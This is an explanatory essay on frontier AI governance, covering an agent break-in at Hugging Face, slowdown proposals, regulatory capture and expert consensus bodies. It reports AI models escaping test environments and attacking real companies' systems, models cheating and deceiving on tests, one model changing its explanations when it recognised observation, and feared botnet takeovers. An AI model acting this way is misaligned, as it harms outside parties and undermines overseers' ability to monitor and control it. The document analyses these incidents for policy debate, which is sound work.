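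This reading fits LeCun's wider view of the technology. According to 박, he said in Seoul that today's AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. He expects progress to come gradually, one field at a time, so that no system could suddenly take over. The exception for software is awkward here, because breaking into computers is largely a software skill.

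Bengio called the break-in "a real-world case that should serve as a wake-up call". He said that controlled tests had shown for months that agents will cheat and deceive to reach goals nobody intended, and that more attacks would follow if development continued on its present path. Jingxuan He, one of the Berkeley researchers, told Doan and Anderson in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* that models had cheated on the test before, though only inside the test environment, and that his team had expected this and built a way to detect it.

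By September, Bengio was comparing the situation to early 2020, when governments acted quickly once they understood the danger of COVID-19 (Digi24, *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” spune că reglementarea AI se apropie de un punct*). He wants institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards to govern AI, with guardrails like those on nuclear arms (The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026).

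Anthropic's experience helps to separate the two explanations. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its own cybersecurity tests. *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, by thezvi, reports that a misunderstanding had left the test environment open to the internet 141,006 times, and that in three of those cases a Claude model broke into a real company's systems. In one case the model stopped when it realised that the target was real, while in the other two it carried on. The tiny proportion fits LeCun's view, since these models were not trying to get out at every opportunity. But an open environment can't explain why one model stopped and others did not. Thezvi concludes that the training meant to make models respect their developers' intentions failed, as did the infrastructure and the supervision, and considers the training failure the most important.

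Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, takes a position between these two. He points out that OpenAI had disabled safeguards that might have prevented the attack, and that the models were following instructions to solve a test, not a goal they had formed themselves. He still calls the attack a wake-up call, because nobody can guarantee that future safeguards will hold.

Even if LeCun is right that better engineering would have prevented the break-in, governments may still need to regulate, because preventable accidents are the usual reason for safety rules. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, replied to Bengio that the incident is evidence about the developer's testing and containment, not about any will in the software. She proposes compulsory testing before release, mandatory incident reporting, and liability. Singh (2026), in *Detecting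 AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, also holds OpenAI responsible for the conditions that made the breach possible. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who concentrate on the models' behaviour may help the company defend itself. The investigators include a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general.

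Some evidence of the danger existed before the break-in, but only inside OpenAI. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, cites a New York Times report that two employees had emailed executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed quickly so the models could be released on time. This is close to the situation Casper and colleagues described, and it supports their tobacco comparison better than anything in their own paper.

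How much the break-in should change an expert's estimate depends on how likely it would have been in a harmless world. In the invented example, Maya starts with a 0.1 per cent probability of the loss and would support the $1 billion rule above 0.5 per cent. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability, she multiplies her odds by the chance of such a break-in if the loss is coming, divided by its chance if it is not. This ratio would have to be about five to change her vote. On LeCun's reading, the break-in reflects careless engineering, which happens whether or not the loss is coming, so the ratio is close to one and she should hardly change her estimate. Someone who agrees with Bengio that this behaviour is an early stage of something worse could defend a much higher ratio.

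The break-in is strong evidence, by the standard of Bommasani and colleagues, that companies' test environments can fail and that current models can then attack outside targets. It is weaker evidence of loss of control, a term Bengio and colleagues reserve for cases with no clear path to regaining control. OpenAI failed to notice the attack, which is different from being unable to stop it. A high bar for evidence would therefore allow rules on test environments, outside evaluation and incident reports now, but this one case would not justify a ban on more capable models.

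The timing matters for the design of such rules. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that within days of OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. But by thezvi's account, OpenAI took more than a week to notice that its model had escaped, and a developer can't shut down a model in response to an escape it hasn't noticed. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on a new model when they release it, and one of the two models was unreleased. Ball and Ramakrishnan had argued a year earlier that duties should cover a developer's activities as a whole, partly because dangerous properties are likely to emerge while a model is still in training.

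If faulty test environments were the main cause of the break-ins, break-ins should become rare once companies repair those environments. If Bengio is right, they should continue and become more serious as models improve. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need a record of every incident after the repairs, including those a company discovers itself and would rather not publish.

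## Calls to slow development and the charge of regulatory capture

Building a full record of incidents would take years, and some researchers doubt that governments can wait that long. Since 2023 they have published several appeals to slow the development of the most capable models, or to ban it beyond a certain point. In 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies began to make similar appeals, and critics accused them of using fear of AI to protect their businesses.

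### Pauses, halts, prohibitions and pacing

A pause stops a kind of work for a fixed time, whatever safety tests show. A conditional halt stops work only if something specified happens, such as a failed safety test, and lasts until the developer has fixed the problem. A prohibition makes a kind of system illegal, either permanently or until certain conditions are met. Coordinated pacing lets work continue but limits its speed, by agreement among several companies or countries.

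The US government has already imposed something close to a conditional halt. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar abilities. In June 2026 Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology, in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), compares the testing regime he proposed to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft.

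These measures place the burden of proof differently. A conditional halt lets a company continue unless someone shows that its model is dangerous, while a prohibition that ends only with proof of safety stops everyone until someone supplies that proof. Because nobody has built superintelligence or can test it, nobody can prove it dangerous or safe, so a conditional halt would allow work on it and such a prohibition would forbid it.

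### What the four calls ask for

| Call | Type | Request | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Pause | Laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and governments step in if they refuse | After at least six months |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibition | Nobody develops superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it |
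| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Preparation for pacing | The US government supports an international effort to create tools for slowing automated AI development | Not applicable, since nobody slows down yet |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | Coordinated pacing | Evaluators work inside each company, democracies agree on limits, then other governments join | No date |

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, organised both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement. The 2023 signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols. The 2025 statement had more than 50,000 signatories when the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. Senator Sanders goes further with his permanent ban, which he and Representative Greg Casar have put into a bill, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls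 for AI Slowdown* (2026).

*Pacing the Frontier* came from people inside the companies. It had 1,134 signatories at its launch on 28 July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. They included Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace of the whole frontier, and that society may need "the option to buy time", a phrase Reece (2026) quotes. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Someone who thinks a slowdown today would be a mistake could still sign the letter.

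In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, but that this does not mean halting training. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that the pace should slow. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them is a much weaker measure, because it would protect the public from misuse of a new model but still let the company use the model privately to build a stronger one.

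In November, Amodei proposed that Congress require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days.

The argument for a coordinated slowdown has four premises:

1. AI capabilities are growing faster than researchers' ability to make the systems safe.
2. Automated AI research could widen this gap.
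3. Companies and governments can check whether others are keeping to an agreed pace.
4. The delay would do more good than harm.

The argument survives without the claim about automated research, although it becomes less urgent. It fails without any of the other three.

### Whether capabilities are outrunning safety work

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. He thinks AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help to build the next generation. He also points to the Hugging Face break-in. He worries that, within 6 to 12 months, equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He has access to unreleased models, but this forecast is an informed guess that outsiders cannot check.

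Test results for GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September, support both sides. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, the share of misaligned outcomes in one of OpenAI's internal tests fell to 3.4 per cent, from 18.8 per cent for an earlier model. This counts against the claim that safety work is falling behind. But OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor, and the model sometimes recognised that it was under observation and changed its explanations. If Astra behaves better when it notices a test, the 3.4 per cent figure may be too low.

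LeCun rejects the premise because he thinks today's AI has little dangerous capability. According to 박, he said in Seoul that it is not clever enough to control humanity, and that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. He argued that systems that depend on learned information don't understand the physical world well enough, and that robots will need an entirely new kind of AI that can predict what happens next.

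His argument is strong against scenarios in which an AI system runs factories or fights wars, since these require competence in the physical world, but much weaker against cyberattacks, which don't. Fine-tuning a model's answers also doesn't fully address the problem of agents that take actions, as OpenAI's agents, with reduced safeguards, did at Hugging Face.

### Whether automated research would speed things up

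*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for the claim about automated research. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Clark and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

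Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean AI-driven research compressing years of progress into months or less. They focus on software because a company can use a better program almost immediately, while a better chip takes years to manufacture. They describe a loop in which AI systems do a growing share of the research, which produces better and cheaper AI systems that then do more research.

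The paper estimates that once AI systems can match expert researchers at the same running cost as today's systems, one frontier company's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. Anthropic reports that AI completed 26 per cent of its research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. Some extrapolations, which the paper calls tentative, suggest that by mid-2028 AI systems will automate research projects that last months.

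Whether the loop accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Economists measure this with a quantity called the returns to research effort, or *r*. In its usual formulation, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total past research effort doubles. If AI systems do all the research and their number grows in step with software efficiency, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. With an invented starting point of six months for the first doubling, the times are:

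| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 months | 7.1 | 8.5 | 10.1 |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 6 months | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

Progress therefore fades when *r* is below 1 and accelerates when it is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three areas of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

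The simple model can't be right for long. At *r* = 1.5 it implies infinitely fast progress after about 29 months, so something else would have to slow the process before then. Chan and colleagues discuss three candidates besides diminishing returns:

- **Limited computing power and data.** Researchers need computers to test their ideas. The limited data available suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody knows whether they must. The supply of internet text is also growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028, although AI systems can sometimes learn from their own attempts instead.
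- **Tasks that resist automation.** A few steps that only people can do could hold up all the others. There are no good data on which steps these would be.
- **Slow processes.** A large training run can take three months or more, however many researchers are waiting for it.

The authors describe the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed. They say that the estimates of *r* rest on limited data and stylised assumptions, and that productivity gains so far are too small to start an explosion. They also report that OpenAI's newest model still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. They conclude only that there is a "coherent pathway" consistent with the evidence.

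LeCun's exceptions for mathematics and software development matter here because AI research consists largely of both. His doubts about language models may still be a good objection, because faster research on them would not help much if the next advance requires a different kind of system. Chan and colleagues count new paradigms among the software advances that AI might produce, but give no evidence that it can produce them reliably. The disagreement could narrow if AI systems either discovered such a paradigm or repeatedly failed to.

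The paper recommends that governments collect data on how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to limit that automation, and prepare emergency plans. It also suggests that officials consider limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, but it does not call for an immediate slowdown. This is closer to the July letter than to Amodei's essay, which calls for companies to start slowing down now.

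### Whether anyone can check a slowdown

Sacks asks why the companies don't simply stop, writing that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence is to agree not to build it, as Huang and Isaac report in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*. The usual answer is that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this problem to the prisoner's dilemma.

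As an invented example, suppose two companies each get 3 points if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each company gains 1 point by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 2 points instead of 3. Now suppose they sign an agreement to slow down, with a penalty of 2 points for a company caught racing. Slowing down is then the better choice only if inspectors catch more than half of all violations, because the expected penalty must exceed the 1 point gained by racing. If nobody can check for violations, both companies still race.

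As Sacks says, the companies could try to agree among themselves, but competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to limit what they produce. Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support.

Amodei's method of checking companies is to use embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access who can see whether a company follows its stated practices. Altman promised to adopt this method too. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

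Anthropic's slowdown shows why access matters. In November it said it had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. As Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside the company had seen the original date or will see when training starts. The blog accepts that there was probably some delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one of more than a month in its stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The 14-day wait is even harder to check, because it exempts safety work and Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capabilities work.

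A slowdown that covered only American companies would also reduce the US lead over China. Senator John Cornyn, a Republican, replied to Amodei that America's adversaries won't slow down, and Trump said he wanted to keep that lead. Amodei puts it at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A wait of 60 to 90 days would equal one-sixth to one-half of that, but the actual loss would be smaller because companies could keep doing research with their older models during the wait.

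Amodei wants to protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and preventing model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. This could buy time for a slowdown, but it also makes Chinese cooperation harder to get. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

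Supporters of a slowdown don't claim to have solved this problem. Those who signed the July letter said that the tools for checking an agreed pace do not exist, and Chan and colleagues want governments to fund research on verifying international agreements. The claim that the pace can be checked is therefore a prediction that someone will build such tools. It is more plausible for a few American companies under one government than for the United States and China.

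### Whether the delay is worth its cost

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models a gold mine for alignment research and believes that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

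Signatories of the 2023 letter could reply that they also wanted to give institutions time. Writing an incident-reporting law does not require a powerful model. But the first American laws on frontier models came more than two years after the letter, so a six-month pause would also have been too short for passing such laws.

Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, so delaying its development by a year could mean another year of deaths from those diseases. Those deaths would be as real as deaths from a future accident, and critics of a slowdown are right to count them. The harm would depend on what was slowed. Requiring developers to wait before using a new model to build its successor would let hospitals and drug companies keep using existing models, while a ban on training would delay better ones. Anthropic has also paused the general release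 of new frontier models until it can better identify misuse, which affects users directly.

Other critics think pacing is too weak. Casar wants to ban systems that are too powerful for people to control, however slowly companies develop them. If nobody ever learns how to control such a system, a slower pace only postpones the danger. Whether a year's delay is worthwhile depends mostly on how much safety researchers could learn in that time, and neither Amodei nor his critics have published an estimate.

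In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". Thezvi wants him to say which objection matters more, and in particular whether he would favour an indefinite pause that every relevant country joined. If he would, better verification could change his position, but if not, he disagrees with the signatories of the 2025 statement about the value of the technology as well as about politics.

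### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulated firms shape rules to serve themselves rather than the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because a government can keep competitors out of a market more effectively than a company can. Lobbying alone is not capture, because a firm may ask for a rule that also benefits everyone else.

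Several critics made the charge in September 2026. Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that their motive was "purely altruistic", and said that demanding their preferred rules in exchange for not building superintelligence would look like blackmail. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the leading companies a cartel and accused them of asking to bend competition rules so that they could dictate terms to everyone else. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that AI companies emphasised security because they planned to sell security products. LeCun's worry about newer competitors, which include his own company, is a version of the same charge.

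Apparently in response to the suggestion that the executives were acting out of self-interest, Bengio said that a slowdown would "cost them financially", according to The News International. This is a good argument about a company that slows down alone, but a weaker one about a slowdown that binds every company, because each would keep its place in the market. Amodei makes this point about market position too, writing that a coordinated strategy would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The companies would still earn less from new models, but they would lose much less than Bengio's reply suggests.

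The charge of regulatory capture mixes three questions: whether the companies have a selfish motive, whether the rules would favour them, and whether the risk is real. Suppose a company that makes smoke alarms lobbies for a law requiring one in every home. The company has a selfish motive and the law would increase its sales, but fires do kill people and the law might be good. It would be a case of capture if, for example, it required a patented feature that only this company sells and that doesn't make homes safer.

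The companies have commercial reasons to like some kinds of slowdown. Chinese companies offer cheaper open models, and a September report by Mozilla put open models, including the Chinese ones, only about four months behind the leading closed American models, according to Tom's Hardware. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, found the timing of the calls suspicious, but she thinks the companies have both safety concerns and "commercial anxiety". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also believes many of the safety views are sincere. Sincere and selfish motives often support the same law. The economist Bruce Yandle's classic example is the American ban on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because it brought them customers.

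Anthropic's Nasdaq listing gives critics another reason for suspicion. Its shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei announced the training delay, and rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh. Investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a serious loss, which counts against Bengio's reply. But this evidence is weak because, as the blog Tech Trenches notes, index funds also had to buy the shares that day. The blog also says that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and quotes Amodei's estimate that the company probably lost "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months by doing so.

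Different measures in the same plan would affect competition differently. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that rules aimed only at frontier companies would let those companies keep newcomers out, since they can afford the lawyers. But a rule that applies only to the largest companies doesn't burden a start-up until it grows large. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier could help smaller companies, because they could catch up while the leaders wait.

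Other measures would favour the leaders more clearly. A limit that the leading companies negotiate among themselves could reduce competition between them. Restrictions on open models would remove their cheapest rivals, although Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on these models. Evaluators could also become too close to the companies they check. Some critics asked whether Anthropic already has too many ties to METR and Redwood Research, the two evaluation groups Amodei mentioned. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley said the companies should not know the regulators or write the rules.

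Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except one it favours. This danger has little to do with company lobbying, and it is a reason to limit officials' discretion, for example by setting the waiting period in law instead of leaving it to an agency.

A company's motive doesn't determine whether its models are dangerous, but it is a good reason not to take the company's word for it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell warned about loss of control well before the companies' chief executives asked for a slowdown, and none of the three runs a company that would gain from a common limit. The evidence from the Hugging Face break-in is also the same whoever benefits from it. But if a claim about risk rests on data that only a company can see, as Amodei's forecast about botnets partly does, outsiders have to trust an interested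 party.

### Who has a stake in the outcome

| Group | Possible gains from a slowdown | Possible losses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI | A common limit could protect their lead | Less revenue from new models; lost ground if rivals ignore the limit |
| Nvidia | Few | Lower chip sales |
| Cohere and other smaller developers | Time to catch up, if limits bind only the leaders | Higher costs, if limits bind them too |
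| LeCun's AMI Labs | Time to develop an alternative to language models | Rules that only large companies can afford to follow |
| Bengio's LawZero | More public money and demand for safety tools | Few |
| METR, Redwood Research and other evaluators | Work, access and influence | Less independence, if companies control their access |

Both sides have large financial stakes. Anthropic was preparing its share sale when Amodei published his September essay, and xAI had raised $20 billion, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Nvidia, whose chief executive dismissed the warnings, sells chips that companies would buy more slowly if AI development slowed, and it had just agreed to pay $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, which distributes open models. The governments of Canada and Germany have announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars for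 LawZero, a nonprofit developing a system to detect deceptive or harmful behaviour by AI agents. Demand for such a system would presumably grow if governments shared Bengio's fears. LawZero has no shareholders, but its work depends on that funding.

LeCun chairs a company that benefits if investors believe that language models have serious limits, so his scepticism matches his business interests. However, he argued for this view for years before founding the company, so he probably founded it because of that view. Ng runs a fund that creates AI start-ups, Li now works for a chipmaker, and Gurley and Sacks are venture capital investors.

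Much of the money for safety research comes from philanthropists with ties to the industry. Open Philanthropy, which funded the Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI risk, draws mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round and helped found the Future of Life Institute. Critics can fairly say that some people who fund warnings about AI have profited from building it. But the Future of Life Institute wants to prohibit superintelligence, which would make Anthropic's future products illegal, so Tallinn's financial interest can't explain its position.

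Experts can also have a stake through their universities and reputations. A professor who has spent ten years predicting or dismissing catastrophe would be embarrassed to be wrong, and disclosure forms don't cover that. Since almost everyone with detailed knowledge has some stake, excluding those who do would leave lawmakers with few experts to consult.

### What would count as evidence of capture

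A motive for regulatory capture is too common to be good evidence that capture has occurred. A rule's text, how officials enforce it and its effect on the market are better evidence.

A proposal's text would be evidence of regulatory capture if it gave companies immediate protection in exchange for vague duties. The Institute for Security and Technology found something like this in a framework that OpenAI proposed in 2026. The framework described the preemption of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods and independent assessors that the duties depend on. If Congress enacted that version, OpenAI would be free of stricter state laws well before anyone could check its compliance. Amodei's proposal looks different because he wants states to be able to exceed the federal minimum, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm.

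Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, whose cost threshold exempted small developers, and Anthropic gave it only cautious support. If incumbents expected frontier regulation to protect them, they should have welcomed the bill. Their response is therefore evidence against the strong claim that the whole campaign for regulation is a plan by large companies, although a company can oppose one bill and try to shape the next one in its favour.

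Thezvi says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and follows a different policy in practice. If that is right, the law is producing paperwork instead of the information legislators intended the public to get. Critics also noticed that Anthropic had not slowed down much by the autumn. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a claim that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. That pace is consistent with hypocrisy, but also with a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down keeps racing until the others agree.

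Enforcement would be evidence of capture if officials regularly took jobs at the companies they had supervised, if companies chose their own evaluators, or if an agency delayed some companies' models while approving similar ones from a favoured rival. Market data could show whether fewer new companies reached the frontier after a law took effect, but other causes would be hard to rule out, since the rising cost of training also keeps newcomers away. Researchers would need to compare companies just above and just below a law's threshold. SB 53 may be the first chance to do this, because its safety-framework duty begins at $500 million in annual revenue. If there were capture, companies approaching that line would struggle to grow past it, while the largest would meet the duty easily and have no fewer incidents.

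## Scientific consensus, joint reports and open letters

Lawmakers often prefer a joint statement to one person's opinion because almost every expert on frontier AI has some stake in the outcome. They may cite a report by a hundred scientists, the findings of a UN panel or a letter with thousands of signatures. Each shows some agreement among experts, but very few show a scientific consensus.

### What a scientific consensus is

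*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) defines scientific consensus as general agreement among the experts in a field, "based on the accumulation of rigorous evidence over time". It defines rigorous evidence as information from methods that are transparent, sound and repeatable by others.

Suppose a town asks ten engineers whether an old bridge can carry heavy lorries. If seven say yes after a quick look, the town has a majority. If all ten sign a statement that the bridge is "broadly adequate for most traffic", it has a compromise, worded vaguely enough to cover their differences. If 200 engineers sign a petition calling the bridge a concern, the town doesn't know how many others would have refused to sign. It has something like a consensus only if engineers measure the steel, test the bridge under load, publish the results and answer one another's objections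 until few are left.

A consensus doesn't have to be unanimous, and experts can agree that something is unknown. If engineers agree that they can't judge a bridge until someone has tested its foundations, the town knows to test them next. The median answer in a survey is not a consensus, because the individual estimates can differ widely, as they did in the AI Impacts surveys.

### Producing evidence, gathering it and agreeing on it

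Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who also led the 2024 and 2025 papers on evidence-based policy, thinks the AI field is good at producing evidence and weaker at synthesising it, and that it has no established way of reaching consensus about policy. A laboratory produces evidence when it tests whether a model helps novices with biology, and reviewers synthesise it when they compare twenty such tests and explain why the results differ. Consensus comes afterwards, when experts who interpret the review differently meet, argue and work out what they can all accept.

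NeurIPS received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025, yet Bommasani points out that researchers know very little about something as basic as what people use the leading models for. AI researchers also give reviews of existing work less prestige than new findings, so fewer people write them. Bommasani considers the International AI Safety Report the best synthesis available, but he doesn't want its writers to take on forming a consensus too, because more than a hundred people already spend many months on the report.

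He wants NeurIPS to do that job and suggests three inexpensive experiments. The conference could set up a year-round working group, run a special track for one year on papers that try to resolve disagreements, and hold debates, surveying its members before and after the conference. He would start with two narrow questions: which tests of AI models are trustworthy, and which thresholds best identify risky models. He would leave out whether governments should regulate AI at all, since the answer depends on political values as well as science.

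### How the climate panel reaches agreement

Bommasani's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. The IPCC has published six main reports, and he says it prepares each one in the following steps.

1. **Nomination.** Governments and organisations nominate experts, using standard forms that list their publications and field.
2. **Selection.** A bureau of experts chooses the authors for their knowledge of the topic. It also looks for a balance of regions, genders, institutions and disciplines.
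3. **Drafting.** The authors work in three groups, on the physical science, on the effects of climate change and on ways to limit it. Each group meets repeatedly and settles disputes by discussion instead of voting.
4. **Review.** Outside experts comment on the drafts in several rounds.
5. **Approval.** Governments go through the summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the evidence.

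IPCC reports also use a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 per cent and "virtually certain" at least 99 per cent. The reports separately rate confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on the strength of the evidence and how far experts agree. These terms let readers follow a question over decades. The 2001 report rated it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. The 2007 report rated it "very likely", and the 2021 report called human influence on the climate "unequivocal".

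Bommasani explains that when IPCC authors can't agree, they widen the stated uncertainty or describe the competing interpretations. The IPCC also attaches comments recording dissent by authors or reviewers. Readers can therefore see that someone disagreed and why, which a list of signatures doesn't show.

Bommasani acknowledges that the procedure's search for agreement can exclude extreme possibilities, because authors most easily agree on numerical estimates of expected outcomes. The IPCC's 2007 numerical range for sea-level rise, for example, left out possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because researchers had no agreed way to estimate them. The problem would be worse for AI, where experts disagree most about extreme risks.

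### How the International AI Safety Report is written

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and led the 96 experts who worked on its first full edition in 2025. They included an advisory panel whose members were nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN. The writers summarise existing research, and the advisers comment on the report as it develops. Under its published principles, they have to explain where and why experts disagree and try to agree on a common text. If they fail, they can note dissenting views.

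Disagreement has been prominent since the interim edition, which preceded the first full one. Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* describes the differing expert opinions in that edition on what current systems could do and on the likelihood of extreme risks such as large-scale unemployment and terrorism. On loss of control, the 2025 edition reported that some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

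The 2026 edition similarly covers disagreement within its discussion of each risk. On jobs, for example, Bengio and colleagues report that some economists expect new work to replace the work AI takes over, while others expect employment and wages to fall. This is honest and easy to follow, but legislators can't see from it how many contributors hold each view. The text would read much the same whether the experts were split ninety to six or evenly.

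Critics can question the evidence as well as the writers. Bommasani notes that the writers may use research that other specialists have not checked through peer review, relying on their own judgement of whether a source is original, influential and open about its methods and limitations. Requiring peer review would exclude much of the newest work, because AI researchers often publish online first, but relying on the writers' judgement makes the choice of writers matter more.

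The selection of contributors was broader than Bengio's role as chair might suggest. Five of the eight researchers at the centre of the dispute over regulation contributed to the 2025 edition: Bengio, Hinton and Russell, who fear catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt most forecasts of it. LeCun, Ng and Li are not on the list of authors. They may not have been invited, or they may have declined or been too busy.

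### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 for three years. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The members come from 37 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, and serve in a personal capacity. The panel must summarise research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI each year without recommending particular policies. Its mandate also covers documenting where scientists disagree, but excludes military uses of AI.

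The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, about three months after its first meeting. The panel (2026) concludes that AI abilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them, and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. It can't yet draw confident conclusions on other questions, including whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, how much it helps non-state groups make biological weapons, and whether existing rules work. The next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the *Preliminary Report*'s web page.

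Ressa told reporters that the panel had required a broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). In the report, the members affirm "broad, but not unilateral" (presumably meaning "unanimous") agreement and add that no member has to endorse every point. They don't say how many members had to agree to include a finding.

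Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that forty experts from different disciplines are bound to disagree, and that the panel smoothed over these disagreements when its mandate was to make them visible. They are researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, and Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel. They want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, explain how it handles minority views, and use calibrated language like the IPCC's.

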